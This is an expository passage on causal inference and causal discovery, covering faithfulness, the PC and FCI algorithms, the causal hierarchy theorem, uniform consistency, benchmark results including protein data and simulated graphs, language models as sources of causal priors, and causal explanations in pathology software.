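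Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, study the general version of this model. X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z stands for all their common causes. If Z affects X with strength a and Y with strength c, and X affects Y with strength b, then

correlation of X and Y = b + ac

For any value of b, some choice of a and c makes the sum 0.8 and keeps the variances at 1. So a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with an effect of any size in either direction.

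Finding no correlation between X and Y is more informative than finding one. Suppose Z is known to come before X, and X before Y. The three possible arrows (Z to X, Z to Y and X to Y) give eight possible graphs. X and Y are unrelated only in the graph with no arrows and in the two graphs whose single arrow starts at Z. None of these has an arrow from X to Y, so researchers who find no correlation can conclude that X does not affect Y, as long as separate effects have not cancelled out. If they do find a correlation, only four of the five remaining graphs have an arrow from X to Y, so they cannot safely conclude whether X affects Y.

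### What a third variable adds

Suppose now that the researchers can measure Z, and that its correlation is 0.8 with X and 0.5 with Y. They can then calculate the partial correlation of X and Y, which is the correlation that remains among people with the same Z:

partial correlation = (r_XY − r_XZ r_ZY) / √[(1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_ZY²)]

For normally distributed variables, a partial correlation of zero means that X and Y are independent once we know Z.

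| Graph | Correlation of X and Y | Partial correlation given Z | Change in Y if someone raises Z by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X ← Z ← Y | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| X ← Z → Y | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X → Z ← Y | 0 | −0.77 | 0 |

The two chains and the fork, in which Z causes both X and Y, produce identical data but differ in what would happen if someone changed Z or X. The collider in the last row produces different data, because X and Y are correlated only once we know Z, as breakfast and diabetes are once we know the patient's glucose.

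Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Tests of independence can at best narrow the search to one class, and some classes are very large. If arrows connect every pair of ten variables, the graph implies no independences, so all 10! = 3,628,800 causal orders fit equally well.

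### The assumptions behind causal discovery

Causal discovery means using an algorithm to infer a causal graph from data. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, 1993) sets out methods that infer the graph's arrows from independences between variables. The simplest of these methods rely on three assumptions.

The causal Markov condition holds that once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing except its own effects can tell us more about it. The probability of any combination of values then splits into one factor per variable:

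P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Robins and colleagues show how it can fail in the smoking model. If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, smoking has a large effect on disease, but the correlation is 0.72 + (0.9 × −0.8) = 0. Someone who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that smoking was harmless.

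The usual defence of faithfulness is that such exact cancellation has probability zero if the three strengths come from any smooth distribution. Robins and colleagues add that many statisticians already rely on faithfulness without saying so, for instance when they drop variables with small regression coefficients from a causal study. They also give a reason to doubt it, which is that four variables can have 18,300 patterns of independence and causal graphs over them can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000.

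The remaining assumption is that there are no hidden common causes: whenever two measured variables share a cause, the data include that cause too.

### The PC algorithm by hand

The PC algorithm is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. We can illustrate it by adding to the breakfast example an alarm that usually sounds when a patient's glucose is high. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, and glucose affects the alarm. A researcher who doesn't know this has records of all four variables for very many patients.

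1. Draw a line between every pair of variables. This gives six lines.
2. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent. Breakfast and diabetes are, so five lines remain.
3. Erase the line between any two variables that are independent given one of their neighbours. Among patients with the same glucose, neither breakfast nor diabetes tells us anything about the alarm, so two more lines go. The three that remain all meet at glucose. In larger graphs, the algorithm repeats this step with two or more neighbours held fixed.
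4. Look for colliders. Breakfast and diabetes have no line between them but share glucose as a neighbour, and they were independent without holding glucose fixed. Glucose must therefore be their common effect, so both lines get arrowheads pointing to it.
5. Work out the other arrows. If the alarm affected glucose, then breakfast and the alarm would be separate causes of glucose, and holding glucose fixed would make them dependent. It made them independent, so the arrow must run from glucose to the alarm.

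Only one of the 543 possible graphs for four variables is left, and it is the right one.

This success depends on having diabetes in the records. With only breakfast, glucose and the alarm, there is no collider, so the algorithm leaves both lines without arrowheads. Three graphs remain possible, and in one of them the alarm raises glucose and glucose makes people eat more breakfast. Knowing that breakfast came first would settle both arrows, because the reasoning in step 5 would then apply.

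### Allowing for hidden causes

Spirtes and colleagues also developed FCI ("fast causal inference"). *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects* explains that FCI does not assume that the data include every common cause. In FCI's graphs, a small circle at the end of a line means that the data do not determine whether there is an arrowhead there.

With the glucose records, FCI still finds that glucose affects the alarm, which the alarm's manufacturer already knew. If only a hidden factor linked glucose and the alarm, nothing would connect breakfast to the alarm, yet patients who eat large breakfasts set it off more often. But FCI can no longer determine whether breakfast affects glucose, which is what matters for a patient's diet, because people who eat large breakfasts might share some other habit that raises their glucose. For that pair, it can establish only that glucose does not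 affect breakfast.

*Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) proves where this limit lies for the effect of one variable, X, on another, Y. The paper keeps the Markov and faithfulness assumptions but allows hidden causes, and it gives three rules for determining whether X affects Y. If none of the rules applies, no analysis based only on independences among the measured variables can determine whether X affects Y.

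### Finding direction from noise

Tests of independence use only part of the information in the data, and a small example shows what else is available. Let X and N be independent fair coin flips, each worth −1 or 1, and let Y = X + N. The best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2.

| Y | How often | X | Error in predicting X (X − Y/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 |
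| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

In the true direction, subtracting X from Y leaves N, which is independent of X. When Y is used to predict X instead, the size of the error depends on Y. If we assume that noise is independent of the cause, we can therefore rule out Y causing X. If X and N were normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, which is why this test could not identify the causal direction behind the correlation of 0.8.

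Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that observational data can determine the whole causal graph, not only its equivalence class, for any number of variables. The proof assumes that all the effects are linear, that the noise terms are independent and not normally distributed, and that there are no loops or hidden common causes.

Patrik Hoyer and colleagues extended the idea in 2009 to nonlinear effects of the form Y = f(X) + N, where the direction can usually be identified even if the noise N is normal. Suppose Y = X² + N, where N is small and X is equally likely to be positive or negative. When Y is near 4, X is near 2 or −2, and when Y is near 0, so is X. The average of X is 0 for every Y, but its spread grows with Y, so X cannot be a function of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. A few combinations of function and noise fit both directions, and the linear, normal case is the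 best known.

These methods replace one causal assumption with another. The coin data could also have come from a process that draws Y first, gives X half the value of Y if Y is −2 or 2, and flips a coin for X if Y is 0. The records would look the same, but setting X would not change Y. An analyst who assumed independent noise would wrongly conclude that X causes Y and could not detect the mistake from the data.

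*Moment Matters* (2026) loosens the assumption about noise. It lets a variable's causes affect its spread as well as its average, with a separate graph for each. For example, a drug's dose might change patients' average blood pressure while their age changes how widely it varies. The paper proves that observational data determine both graphs if the average depends nonlinearly on its causes, the variance follows a piecewise function that isn't constant, and the noise is normal. It also assumes no hidden common causes, loops or superfluous arrows. The coins show why such extra conditions are needed. If the spread of the noise may depend on the cause, the process that draws Y first becomes an acceptable model, so the data no longer determine the direction.

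### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that assumptions are needed in almost every case. They use structural causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each variable from its causes and from random background factors. A complete model determines the answer to every question at three levels, which are seeing, doing and imagining. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every such model, the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

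Observational data alone can never determine the effects of interventions, because for every causal model there is another that produces the same data but predicts different effects. If some variables are correlated, all the correlations can come from one hidden cause in the second model. If no variables are correlated, the second model can include an effect that a hidden factor masks.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such masking, in which half the patients receive a treatment and half recover, with no correlation between the two. The treatment may simply do nothing. But the same records could come from a process in which two hidden coins determine what happens to each patient:

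| First coin | Second coin | Treated? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. Treating everyone would still raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%, because the patients who would recover only with treatment are all in the untreated group.

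A randomised trial would reveal this effect, but trials usually don't settle questions about what would have happened had things been different. They can in some cases, such as a model in which Y always equals X.

In the invented hospital, between 21% and 26% of the asthmatic patients who survived intensive care would have died under ordinary care. Further assumptions can again give an exact answer. If intensive care never kills anyone who would have survived ordinary care, the figure is 21%. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) looks for more general assumptions that would settle such counterfactual questions.

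The theorem concerns observational data used without causal assumptions. As Bareinboim and colleagues warn, it does not mean that observational data are useless for finding causes. Given the causal graph of the invented hospital, the adjustment formula correctly calculates from the records alone how many patients would die if all of them received ordinary care. The theorem also leaves room for causal discovery, which relies on faithfulness, an assumption about causes. But more data or computing power cannot make up for missing assumptions. A much larger neural network trained on the same pneumonia records still could not learn from them alone what would happen if doctors changed the treatment.

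### "No causes in, no causes out"

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made the same point in a 1989 slogan: "no causes in, no causes out". Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, calls it profound and takes it to mean that causal conclusions need substantive assumptions that the vocabulary of statistics cannot express. Cartwright (2011) applies it to randomised trials as well. They also need causal premises, but random assignment and blinding help to make those premises true. In most other studies, support for the premises has to come from outside the study's design.

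The PC algorithm assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, which are causal assumptions, so it is not a counterexample to the slogan. Unlike most causal assumptions, these two are not specific to a subject such as glucose or smoking. Cartwright doubts that such general assumptions can be relied on, and Glymour defends them against her in *Rabbit Hunting* (1999).

Cartwright's example against the Markov condition is a factory that makes a chemical for a sewage plant. The process works at random on 80% of days and emits a pollutant whenever it works. When the city uses this factory, the chemical and the pollutant therefore occur together 80% of the time. If they were independent given their common cause, as the Markov condition requires, they would occur together only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time.

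Glymour replies that the factory is imaginary, and challenges readers to violate the condition with light bulbs, batteries or household chemicals. He argues that apparent violations in real systems come from leaving out a cause. For example, if the temperature of the vat determined whether the process worked on a given day, the chemical and the pollutant would be independent once we knew the temperature. This is persuasive for ordinary machinery, but it is little help to a researcher whose data don't include the temperature.

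James Woodward's account of explanation underlies many what-if tests. He and Daniel Hausman tried to prove the Markov condition from the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Cartwright (2006) argues in *From metaphysics to method* that their proof is invalid.

An experiment in Texas and Georgia illustrates the dispute over faithfulness. Researchers randomly chose newly released prisoners to receive monthly payments for six months. A year later, those who had been paid were no less likely to have been rearrested than those who had not. The project's leaders nonetheless concluded that the payments reduced crime. They supposed that the money had also discouraged people from working, that unemployment had led to more crime, and that the two effects had cancelled out. Hans Zeisel, a sociologist on the project's committee, resigned in protest.

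Glymour and his colleagues agreed with Zeisel that the payments probably had no effect. Cartwright objected that the answer depends on whether unemployment leads to crime, which nobody had checked. Glymour replied that anyone who expects effects to cancel in this way can never conclude from a trial that a treatment does nothing, since one can always imagine a second effect that hides the first.

But opposing effects are sometimes plausible. *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, a set of lecture notes, describes Cartwright's example of contraceptive pills. The pills can cause thrombosis through a chemical they produce in the body, but they can also prevent it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. Women who take the pill may have more thrombosis, less, or the same amount, depending on the strengths of these effects. Systems that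 regulate themselves are a harder problem for faithfulness. A good thermostat keeps a house at the same temperature in any weather, so indoor temperature barely correlates with the weather or the heating, although both affect it. The body regulates its temperature and blood sugar in a similar way, so medical researchers have less reason than most to treat cancellation as a coincidence.

Glymour also lists five cases in which independent evidence supported what the algorithms had found, including a greenhouse experiment on marsh grass. He adds that the programs' output is often that nothing can be inferred, and sees this as an advantage over methods that always produce an answer.

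### How much data is enough?

Even if effects never cancel exactly, they can come close. In the smoking model, changing b from 0.72 to 0.73 restores faithfulness, but the correlation is only 0.01. Researchers would need about 78,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it with an ordinary test at the 5% level. If b is 0.721, they would need about 7.8 million. With far fewer people, they would probably detect no correlation and conclude that smoking has no effect, even though its effect is very large.

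Robins and colleagues prove that no method can escape this problem. They distinguish between two guarantees that a method might offer as the sample size n grows:

pointwise consistency: for each process P, the probability of a wrong answer under P → 0

uniform consistency: the largest probability of a wrong answer under any P → 0

For uniform consistency, missing an effect counts as a mistake only if the effect exceeds some minimum size, which can be as small as one likes. With a uniformly consistent method, there is a sample size that is large enough whatever process produced the data. With a pointwise consistent method, the required size depends on that unknown process, so researchers can never know whether they have reached it.

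If there may be hidden common causes, pointwise consistent methods exist under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, but uniformly consistent ones do not. This remains true if researchers measure more variables, or if they rule out hidden causes but have to infer the order of events from the data. For the same reason, no valid confidence interval for the causal effect is certain to narrow to the true value. A randomised experiment avoids the problem because random assignment removes the arrow from Z to X. In the smoking model, this sets a to 0, so the correlation reflects only b.

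The result still holds in a weaker form under Bayesian analysis. As the sample grows, nearly cancelling processes make up a smaller share of the possibilities, so analysts who start with fixed, smooth beliefs will eventually reach the right answer where the data allow one. But if they consider the absence of confounding very unlikely relative to the size of their sample, the evidence never becomes decisive.

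Two of the paper's four authors, Spirtes and Scheines, work on these methods themselves, and Glymour had already conceded in 1999 that convergence was not uniform. They dispute how much this matters. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) responds by strengthening the faithfulness assumption. Roughly, it assumes that a correlation or partial correlation is either zero because of the graph or larger than some minimum. The usual algorithms, in some cases with modifications, then become uniformly consistent even when the order of events is unknown. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects*, by Spirtes and Jiji Zhang, later showed that a weaker version of this assumption is enough.

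The stronger assumption is harder to defend than the original. In the smoking model with a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, ordinary faithfulness excludes only b = 0.72. If the minimum correlation is 0.05, the stronger version excludes every value of b between 0.67 and 0.77. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) observes that researchers justify some causal assumptions by expert knowledge and others on the grounds that they rule out a negligible share of possibilities. The range excluded here is not negligible, so researchers would need expert knowledge of smoking to justify ruling it out.

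Researchers who have such knowledge can also use it more directly. Robins and colleagues mention sensitivity analysis, which calculates how a conclusion changes with the amount of hidden confounding. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, as in the original example, and experts know that X comes before Y and that the hidden common cause affects each of them with a strength of at most 0.5. Then ac lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so b must lie between 0.55 and 1.05. Because b is positive, the experts can conclude that raising X would raise Y, even if they don't know what the hidden cause is.

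## How causal discovery performs on data, with and without prior knowledge

The proofs show what an algorithm could learn from unlimited data if its assumptions held. Real data sets are limited and usually break some of the assumptions, so researchers also run the algorithms on data where they already know which variables cause which, and count the mistakes.

### Scoring a graph

The most common score is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of missing, extra and reversed arrows in the estimated graph compared with the true one. For example, if an algorithm analyses the records of breakfast, diabetes, glucose and the alarm and makes one mistake of each kind, its SHD is 3.

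| True graph | Estimated graph | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast → glucose | Breakfast → glucose | None |
| Diabetes → glucose | Glucose → diabetes | Reversed arrow |
| Glucose → alarm | – | Missing arrow |
| – | Diabetes → alarm | Extra arrow |

The SHD is 3. Many studies also report F1, which combines precision (the share of estimated arrows that are correct) with recall (the share of true arrows that the algorithm found):

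F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision and recall are both 1/3, so F1 is also 1/3. A graph with no arrows would have an F1 of 0 but the same SHD of 3. An algorithm that produces incorrect arrows can therefore have an SHD no worse than one that produces no arrows.

The SHD also counts every mistake equally. Missing only the alarm's arrow and reversing only the diabetes arrow each give an SHD of 1. The first mistake would hardly matter to a doctor, but the second implies that lowering a patient's glucose would cure diabetes. A better test is whether the graph correctly predicts the effects of interventions. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 conference papers and found that fewer than one in ten used such a test.

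### The protein data

Real data with known causes are scarce because someone has to establish the causes by other means, ideally by experimenting on almost every variable. Climate scientists cannot run such experiments, and neuroscientists record only thousands of neurons out of billions. Geneticists can switch genes off, but the intervention sometimes affects other genes or leaves the target gene partly active.

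The standard test on real data comes from a 2005 study by Karen Sachs and colleagues. They measured 11 proteins and phospholipids (fatty molecules) in 7,466 individual immune cells under nine conditions, which included interventions on particular molecules. They also supplied a reference graph based on the biological literature, and the version in common use has 17 arrows.

This reference graph is uncertain. Brouillard and colleagues, who include Sachs, point out that it differs between studies and often omits feedback loops. They also found that 35% of the papers with real data used no other real data set, and that the best reported SHD had levelled off at about 12, compared with 17 for an empty graph.

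*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a neural network of the same name, trained on simulated data sets to produce a causal graph directly from a table of data. The paper compares the network with the PC algorithm and with GES and GRaSP, which search for the graph that best fits the data.

| Method | F1, 853 observational cells | SHD | F1, all 7,466 cells | SHD |
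|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| PC | 0.387 | 17 | 0.439 | 21 |
| GES | 0.387 | 17 | 0.192 | 31 |
| GRaSP | 0.387 | 17 | 0.355 | 30 |
| FoundCause | 0.077 | 16 | 0.462 | 13 |

On the observational cells, the algorithms PC, GES and GRaSP each linked eight of the 17 correct pairs and no incorrect ones. But they left six of these links undirected, and the published counts imply that the other two were reversed. FoundCause linked nine correct pairs but reversed eight of them. So the algorithms found about half of the links but almost none of the directions, at least according to the reference graph.

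Using all the cells did not help every method. PC now linked 11 correct pairs but added 13 false arrows, possibly because pooling the nine conditions makes the condition a hidden common cause of the molecules it affects. Another pretrained network, TabCausal-v2, had the highest F1 on all the cells, at 0.529.

Engineers can also build a system whose causal structure they know. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices with variables that a computer can set directly. Blöbaum and colleagues compared methods on data from one of them, a light tunnel whose causal graph has 39 arrows among 20 variables. F1 ranged from 0 to 0.689. CDFM, also a pretrained network, scored highest, and PC scored 0.097.

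### Simulations that gave the answer away

Most tests of causal discovery use simulated data, because researchers who write the equations know the true graph. But simulated data can contain clues to the graph that real data might not. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found such a clue in the variables' variances.

A chain of three variables shows the problem. Let X₁ be random noise, let X₂ equal X₁ plus new noise, and let X₃ equal X₂ plus new noise, where each noise term has variance 1. The variables then have variances of 1, 2 and 3, so sorting them by variance gives the causal order.

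Reisach and colleagues measured how often this works by calculating the share of causal paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. In their simulations, which followed common practice, the share averaged above 94%. They then wrote a simple program that sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to choose each variable's causes from those before it. It did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms. When the researchers rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS did far worse.

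In real data, a variable's variance depends partly on the choice of units. Recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 without changing what causes what. In the protein data, variance rose along 57% of paths, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Rescaling the finished data leaves some clues to the causal direction. In the three-variable chain, the correlation is 0.71 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.82 between X₂ and X₃, and rescaling does not change these values. An algorithm could still guess the direction by assuming that correlations grow stronger along the chain.

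Later benchmarks generate data with less of these patterns, but Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that this introduces other distortions. For example, standardising the variances, as one benchmark does, also restricts effect strengths and brings the data closer to the near-cancellations that make faithfulness unreliable. Kugler and colleagues suspect that no benchmark can be neutral. They also question whether the variance pattern should always count as a flaw, since a 2025 study found signs of similar patterns in some real data.

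Their own experiments show that the type of graph affects which algorithm does better. They compared FLOP, which looks only for the correct equivalence class, with DirectLiNGAM, which uses the shape of the noise to find the direction of every edge. FLOP did better on random graphs of 50 variables, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. Such graphs usually have few equivalents, so FLOP had few directions to guess. DirectLiNGAM did better on chains of 50 variables without colliders, where each equivalence class contained 50 graphs. Tests on random graphs alone would not have revealed FLOP's weakness on these chains.

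### Wider tests in 2026

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Of these, 1,000 had unnamed variables and randomly varied equations, 100 represented processes such as the effect of wildfire smoke on health, and 100 used scientific formulas. Each method received 1,000 rows of observational data per system.

| Mean F1, observational data | Unnamed variables | Named processes | Scientific formulas |
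|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The last row is a control that works like the variance-sorting program but puts the variables in random order. NOTEARS scored no higher on F1 than this control, and PC scored only slightly higher, but both had much lower SHDs because they added fewer false arrows. Even a perfect run of PC would leave the direction of some arrows undetermined.

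The ranking changed on 13 real data sets with published graphs. CDFM had the highest F1, 0.39, followed by TabCausal with 0.34, while FoundCause fell to 0.21. The published graphs may contain mistakes, but the drop also fits Li and colleagues' concern that when a pretrained network is tested on simulations similar to those it learned from, its score partly reflects that similarity. FoundCause was narrowly ahead in its developers' tests on their own 14 data sets, with an average F1 of 0.531 against 0.516 for GRaSP, but several of those data sets were simulated.

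More observational data would not solve the problem. On simulated systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000.

Hidden common causes are even harder to find. Blöbaum and colleagues removed a random 15% of the variables from each of their 14 data sets and checked whether methods could identify the pairs of variables that a removed variable had confounded. FoundCause had an F1 of 0.087, FCI 0.064 and CDFM 0.052. If one of these methods reports no confounding between a treatment and a recovery, that gives a doctor little reason to believe there is none.

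### Striking out graphs

Prior knowledge can help because it rules out causal graphs that the data cannot. Suppose researchers measure three proteins, A, B and C, and find that A and C are independent once they know B. Three graphs imply this pattern.

| Graph | Possible if A acts first? | Possible if C cannot affect B? | What changes if researchers block B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Yes | Yes | C only |
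| A ← B ← C | No | No | A only |
| A ← B → C | No | Yes | A and C |

Of the three graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, only the first is possible if A is known to act first. Knowing that C cannot affect B rules out the second but leaves the other two. Blocking B in an experiment would identify the right graph in every case. Blocking C would be less useful, because if neither A nor B changed, the first and third graphs would both remain possible.

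Time order is often the easiest of these to obtain. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (Bang, Witte and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its value with an imaginary study of children that records seven variables in early life, childhood and adolescence. The true graph has seven arrows, and independences among the variables determine the direction of only two. Time order directly determines two more, including the one from parental education to the child's screen time.

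Two more directions then follow, including one from screen time to sleep, by the same reasoning that gave the arrow from glucose to the alarm. Only the line between parental education and breastfeeding, both from early life, still has no arrowhead.

### Measured gains from time order and experts

Bang and colleagues also simulated data from graphs of 10, 20 and 40 variables and gave a version of PC no time order, a rough one or a detailed one. With more detail, the algorithm found more of the true links, with little or no increase in the share of false ones. This improvement is separate from the gain in link directions. Later variables cannot cause earlier ones, so the algorithm can skip tests that hold later variables fixed, which leaves fewer chances for statistical errors.

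For the same reason, the algorithm should use the time order from the start instead of correcting the finished graph. In one of their examples, a single false finding of independence leads PC to draw two arrows backwards in time. With the time order built in, PC recovers the whole graph despite the error.

Prior knowledge can also make the result more accurate while leaving more graphs possible. In another example, the true graph is one of ten equivalent graphs. After one mistaken test, PC narrows the choice to three graphs, all wrong. Using the time order avoids that test and leaves six graphs, including the true one. A user who preferred the result that ruled out more graphs would choose the three wrong graphs.

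In *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information*, Larsen, Ekstrøm and Petersen (2025) found in simulations that adding time order also improved GES, and that time-ordered GES balanced missed and false arrows better than a time-ordered version of PC.

These simulations assume that the prior knowledge is correct, which is usually reasonable for dates in a patient's record but less so for expert opinion about what causes what. Bang and colleagues mention a study of depression in early old age in which graphs from different experts and an algorithm differed considerably. The experts later found several of the algorithm's arrows plausible. This might mean that the algorithm had found something they missed, or only that people can think of a reason for almost any arrow.

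### Measured gains from experiments

Experiments rely less on opinion. Li and colleagues measured their value by replacing 200 of the 1,000 observational rows with data from interventions.

| Mean F1, without → with interventions | Unnamed variables | Named processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIES | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.52 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.47 → 0.53 |
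| CauScale | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.21 → 0.28 |
| IGSP | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.21 → 0.16 |

The gains are small considering that intervening on all but one variable would, in theory, determine the whole graph. Two hundred rows provide little information about each intervention when a system has dozens of variables, and the methods also had fewer observational rows. IGSP, which needs enough rows per intervention for its statistical tests, mostly did worse. In a separate test, its F1 fell from 0.40 to 0.13 when the interventions changed several variables at once, while the scores of GIES and TabCausal hardly changed. Researchers planning an experiment therefore need an algorithm that can use the kind of data it will produce.

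### Asking a language model

Experts and experiments are expensive, but a language model can quickly predict whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models could identify the direction of causation between known pairs of variables with high accuracy. This is hard for algorithms that use only the numerical data. On a standard set of 102 real pairs, FoundCause identified the right direction for 78 (76%), and none of the other general-purpose methods in the comparison exceeded 68%.

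The main objection is that the models' training text probably contained the answers. A model trained on descriptions of air being colder on mountains can answer the altitude question without discovering anything. This matters less if the model is only a source of prior knowledge, since that can also come from a textbook. But people use causal discovery mainly to find relations that nobody has established yet, and accuracy on well-known pairs doesn't show how well a model would find new ones.

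Language models may also be able to answer tests on whole graphs from memory. *CauScientist* (2026) includes a comparison in which two Qwen3 models from 2025 propose a graph from information about the variables, without any statistical check. The four test graphs come from a public repository. One of them, a small model of lung disease called Asia, dates from 1988 and is among the most widely used in the field, so a language model could reproduce its arrows from memory.

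To separate memory from reasoning, researchers can replace variable names with meaningless labels or invent new systems. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) invented systems by generating short computer programs, each with a visible input x and a hidden random number r. In one program, the output is r − x if x is 15 or less. For larger x, the output is x + r if r is below 5 and r × x otherwise.

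If the program received x = 10 and returned −4, what would it have returned for x = 20? The hidden number r must have been 6, so it would have returned 6 × 20 = 120. This is a question about imagining, the top level of Pearl's hierarchy. The researchers also asked an easier version that gave the value of r, which makes it a question about doing.

Strong models of the time, including o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, were 25% to 40% less accurate on the harder version. They could run the program correctly but often failed to work out the hidden number from what had happened. o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet date from 2025, so later models may do better. Vashishtha and colleagues also improved smaller models' accuracy by rewarding correct answers during training, and this carried over to new kinds of program and to word problems.

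This test measures reasoning about causes that the model can read in the program, so it does not show whether a model knows which protein affects which. When a language model proposes an arrow between real variables, researchers should treat it as an assumption until data or a reliable source supports it. In the imaginary study of children, fixing two arrows by time order determined two more, so a wrong arrow from a language model could lead the algorithm to get other arrows wrong.

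### Telling users where the arrows come from

An explanation based on an estimated graph inherits the graph's mistakes. For example, if PC misses the only arrow connecting a real cause to the outcome, Causal SHAP will give that cause a score of zero.

Causal SHAP can also hide uncertainty about causal direction. When several graphs fit the data equally well, the IDA algorithm calculates an effect for each, and Ng and colleagues use the mean. Suppose X raises Y by 0.8 in one graph and has no effect in the other. The mean is 0.4, which is wrong whichever graph is correct, and a user who sees only a bar chart would not know that the data fit both graphs.

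Users therefore need to know whether each arrow comes from an independence in the data, time order, an experiment, an expert's judgement or a language model's suggestion. They also need to know which lines could point either way. A doctor who sees that an arrow from a drug to a symptom rests on an expert's assumption can compare that assumption with clinical experience. If the arrow comes from observational data, the doctor can ask which common causes are missing from the records.

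## Whether clinicians need causal explanations

Researchers in medicine, where the term causability arose, disagree about whether clinicians need causal explanations or only accurate predictions. Questioning an arrow in a causal graph takes time, and a doctor may not need the graph if the system's predictions are reliable.

### Retracing a decision

Holzinger and colleagues argue that doctors must be able to retrace how software reached a diagnosis, because they are responsible for the diagnosis even if the software suggested it. Holzinger adds that people need to stay in control for social, ethical and legal reasons. A pathologist should be able to ask why the cells in an image are smaller and closer together, and what the system would conclude if they were slightly bigger.

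Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, proposes that high-stakes decisions rely only on models that people can read. Holzinger rejects this because it would rule out the methods that currently perform best. Even a readable model can mislead people about causes, as the pneumonia model did by making asthma look protective.

Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, turn the argument into demands on software that analyses scanned tissue slides. Such software can fail in ways that its users don't expect. Its accuracy may drop when another laboratory stains its slides differently, and one program for recognising melanoma responded to the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin. Plass and colleagues want the interface to provide:

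- information on request about the algorithm, its validation, and the data used for training and testing
- the medical factors that contributed to a result
- explanations that fit the user's prior knowledge and needs
- answers to "why" and "what-if" questions
- an easy way to correct the program's mistakes

The interface should do all this without slowing the user's main task. Users also need it for different reasons. A pathologist who disagrees with the program has to decide whether to rely on it, and a laboratory's quality staff have to know whether the program works on their own slides. Only medical researchers necessarily need to understand causes in the world, because they want to know whether a pattern the program found is causal.

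One of the paper's examples is a program that measures Ki-67, a protein in dividing cells. Pathologists use the percentage of tumour nuclei that stain for it to judge how fast a tumour is growing. Plass and colleagues want the program to mark each nucleus as positive or negative and calculate the percentage from the marks. Suppose it marks 44 of 200 nuclei as positive, which gives 22%. A pathologist who finds that eight of the 44 are really negative can work out that the result should be 36/200, or 18%. The marks let the pathologist check the result and predict how a correction would change it, but they don't show why the program judged a particular nucleus positive or why the tumour is growing.

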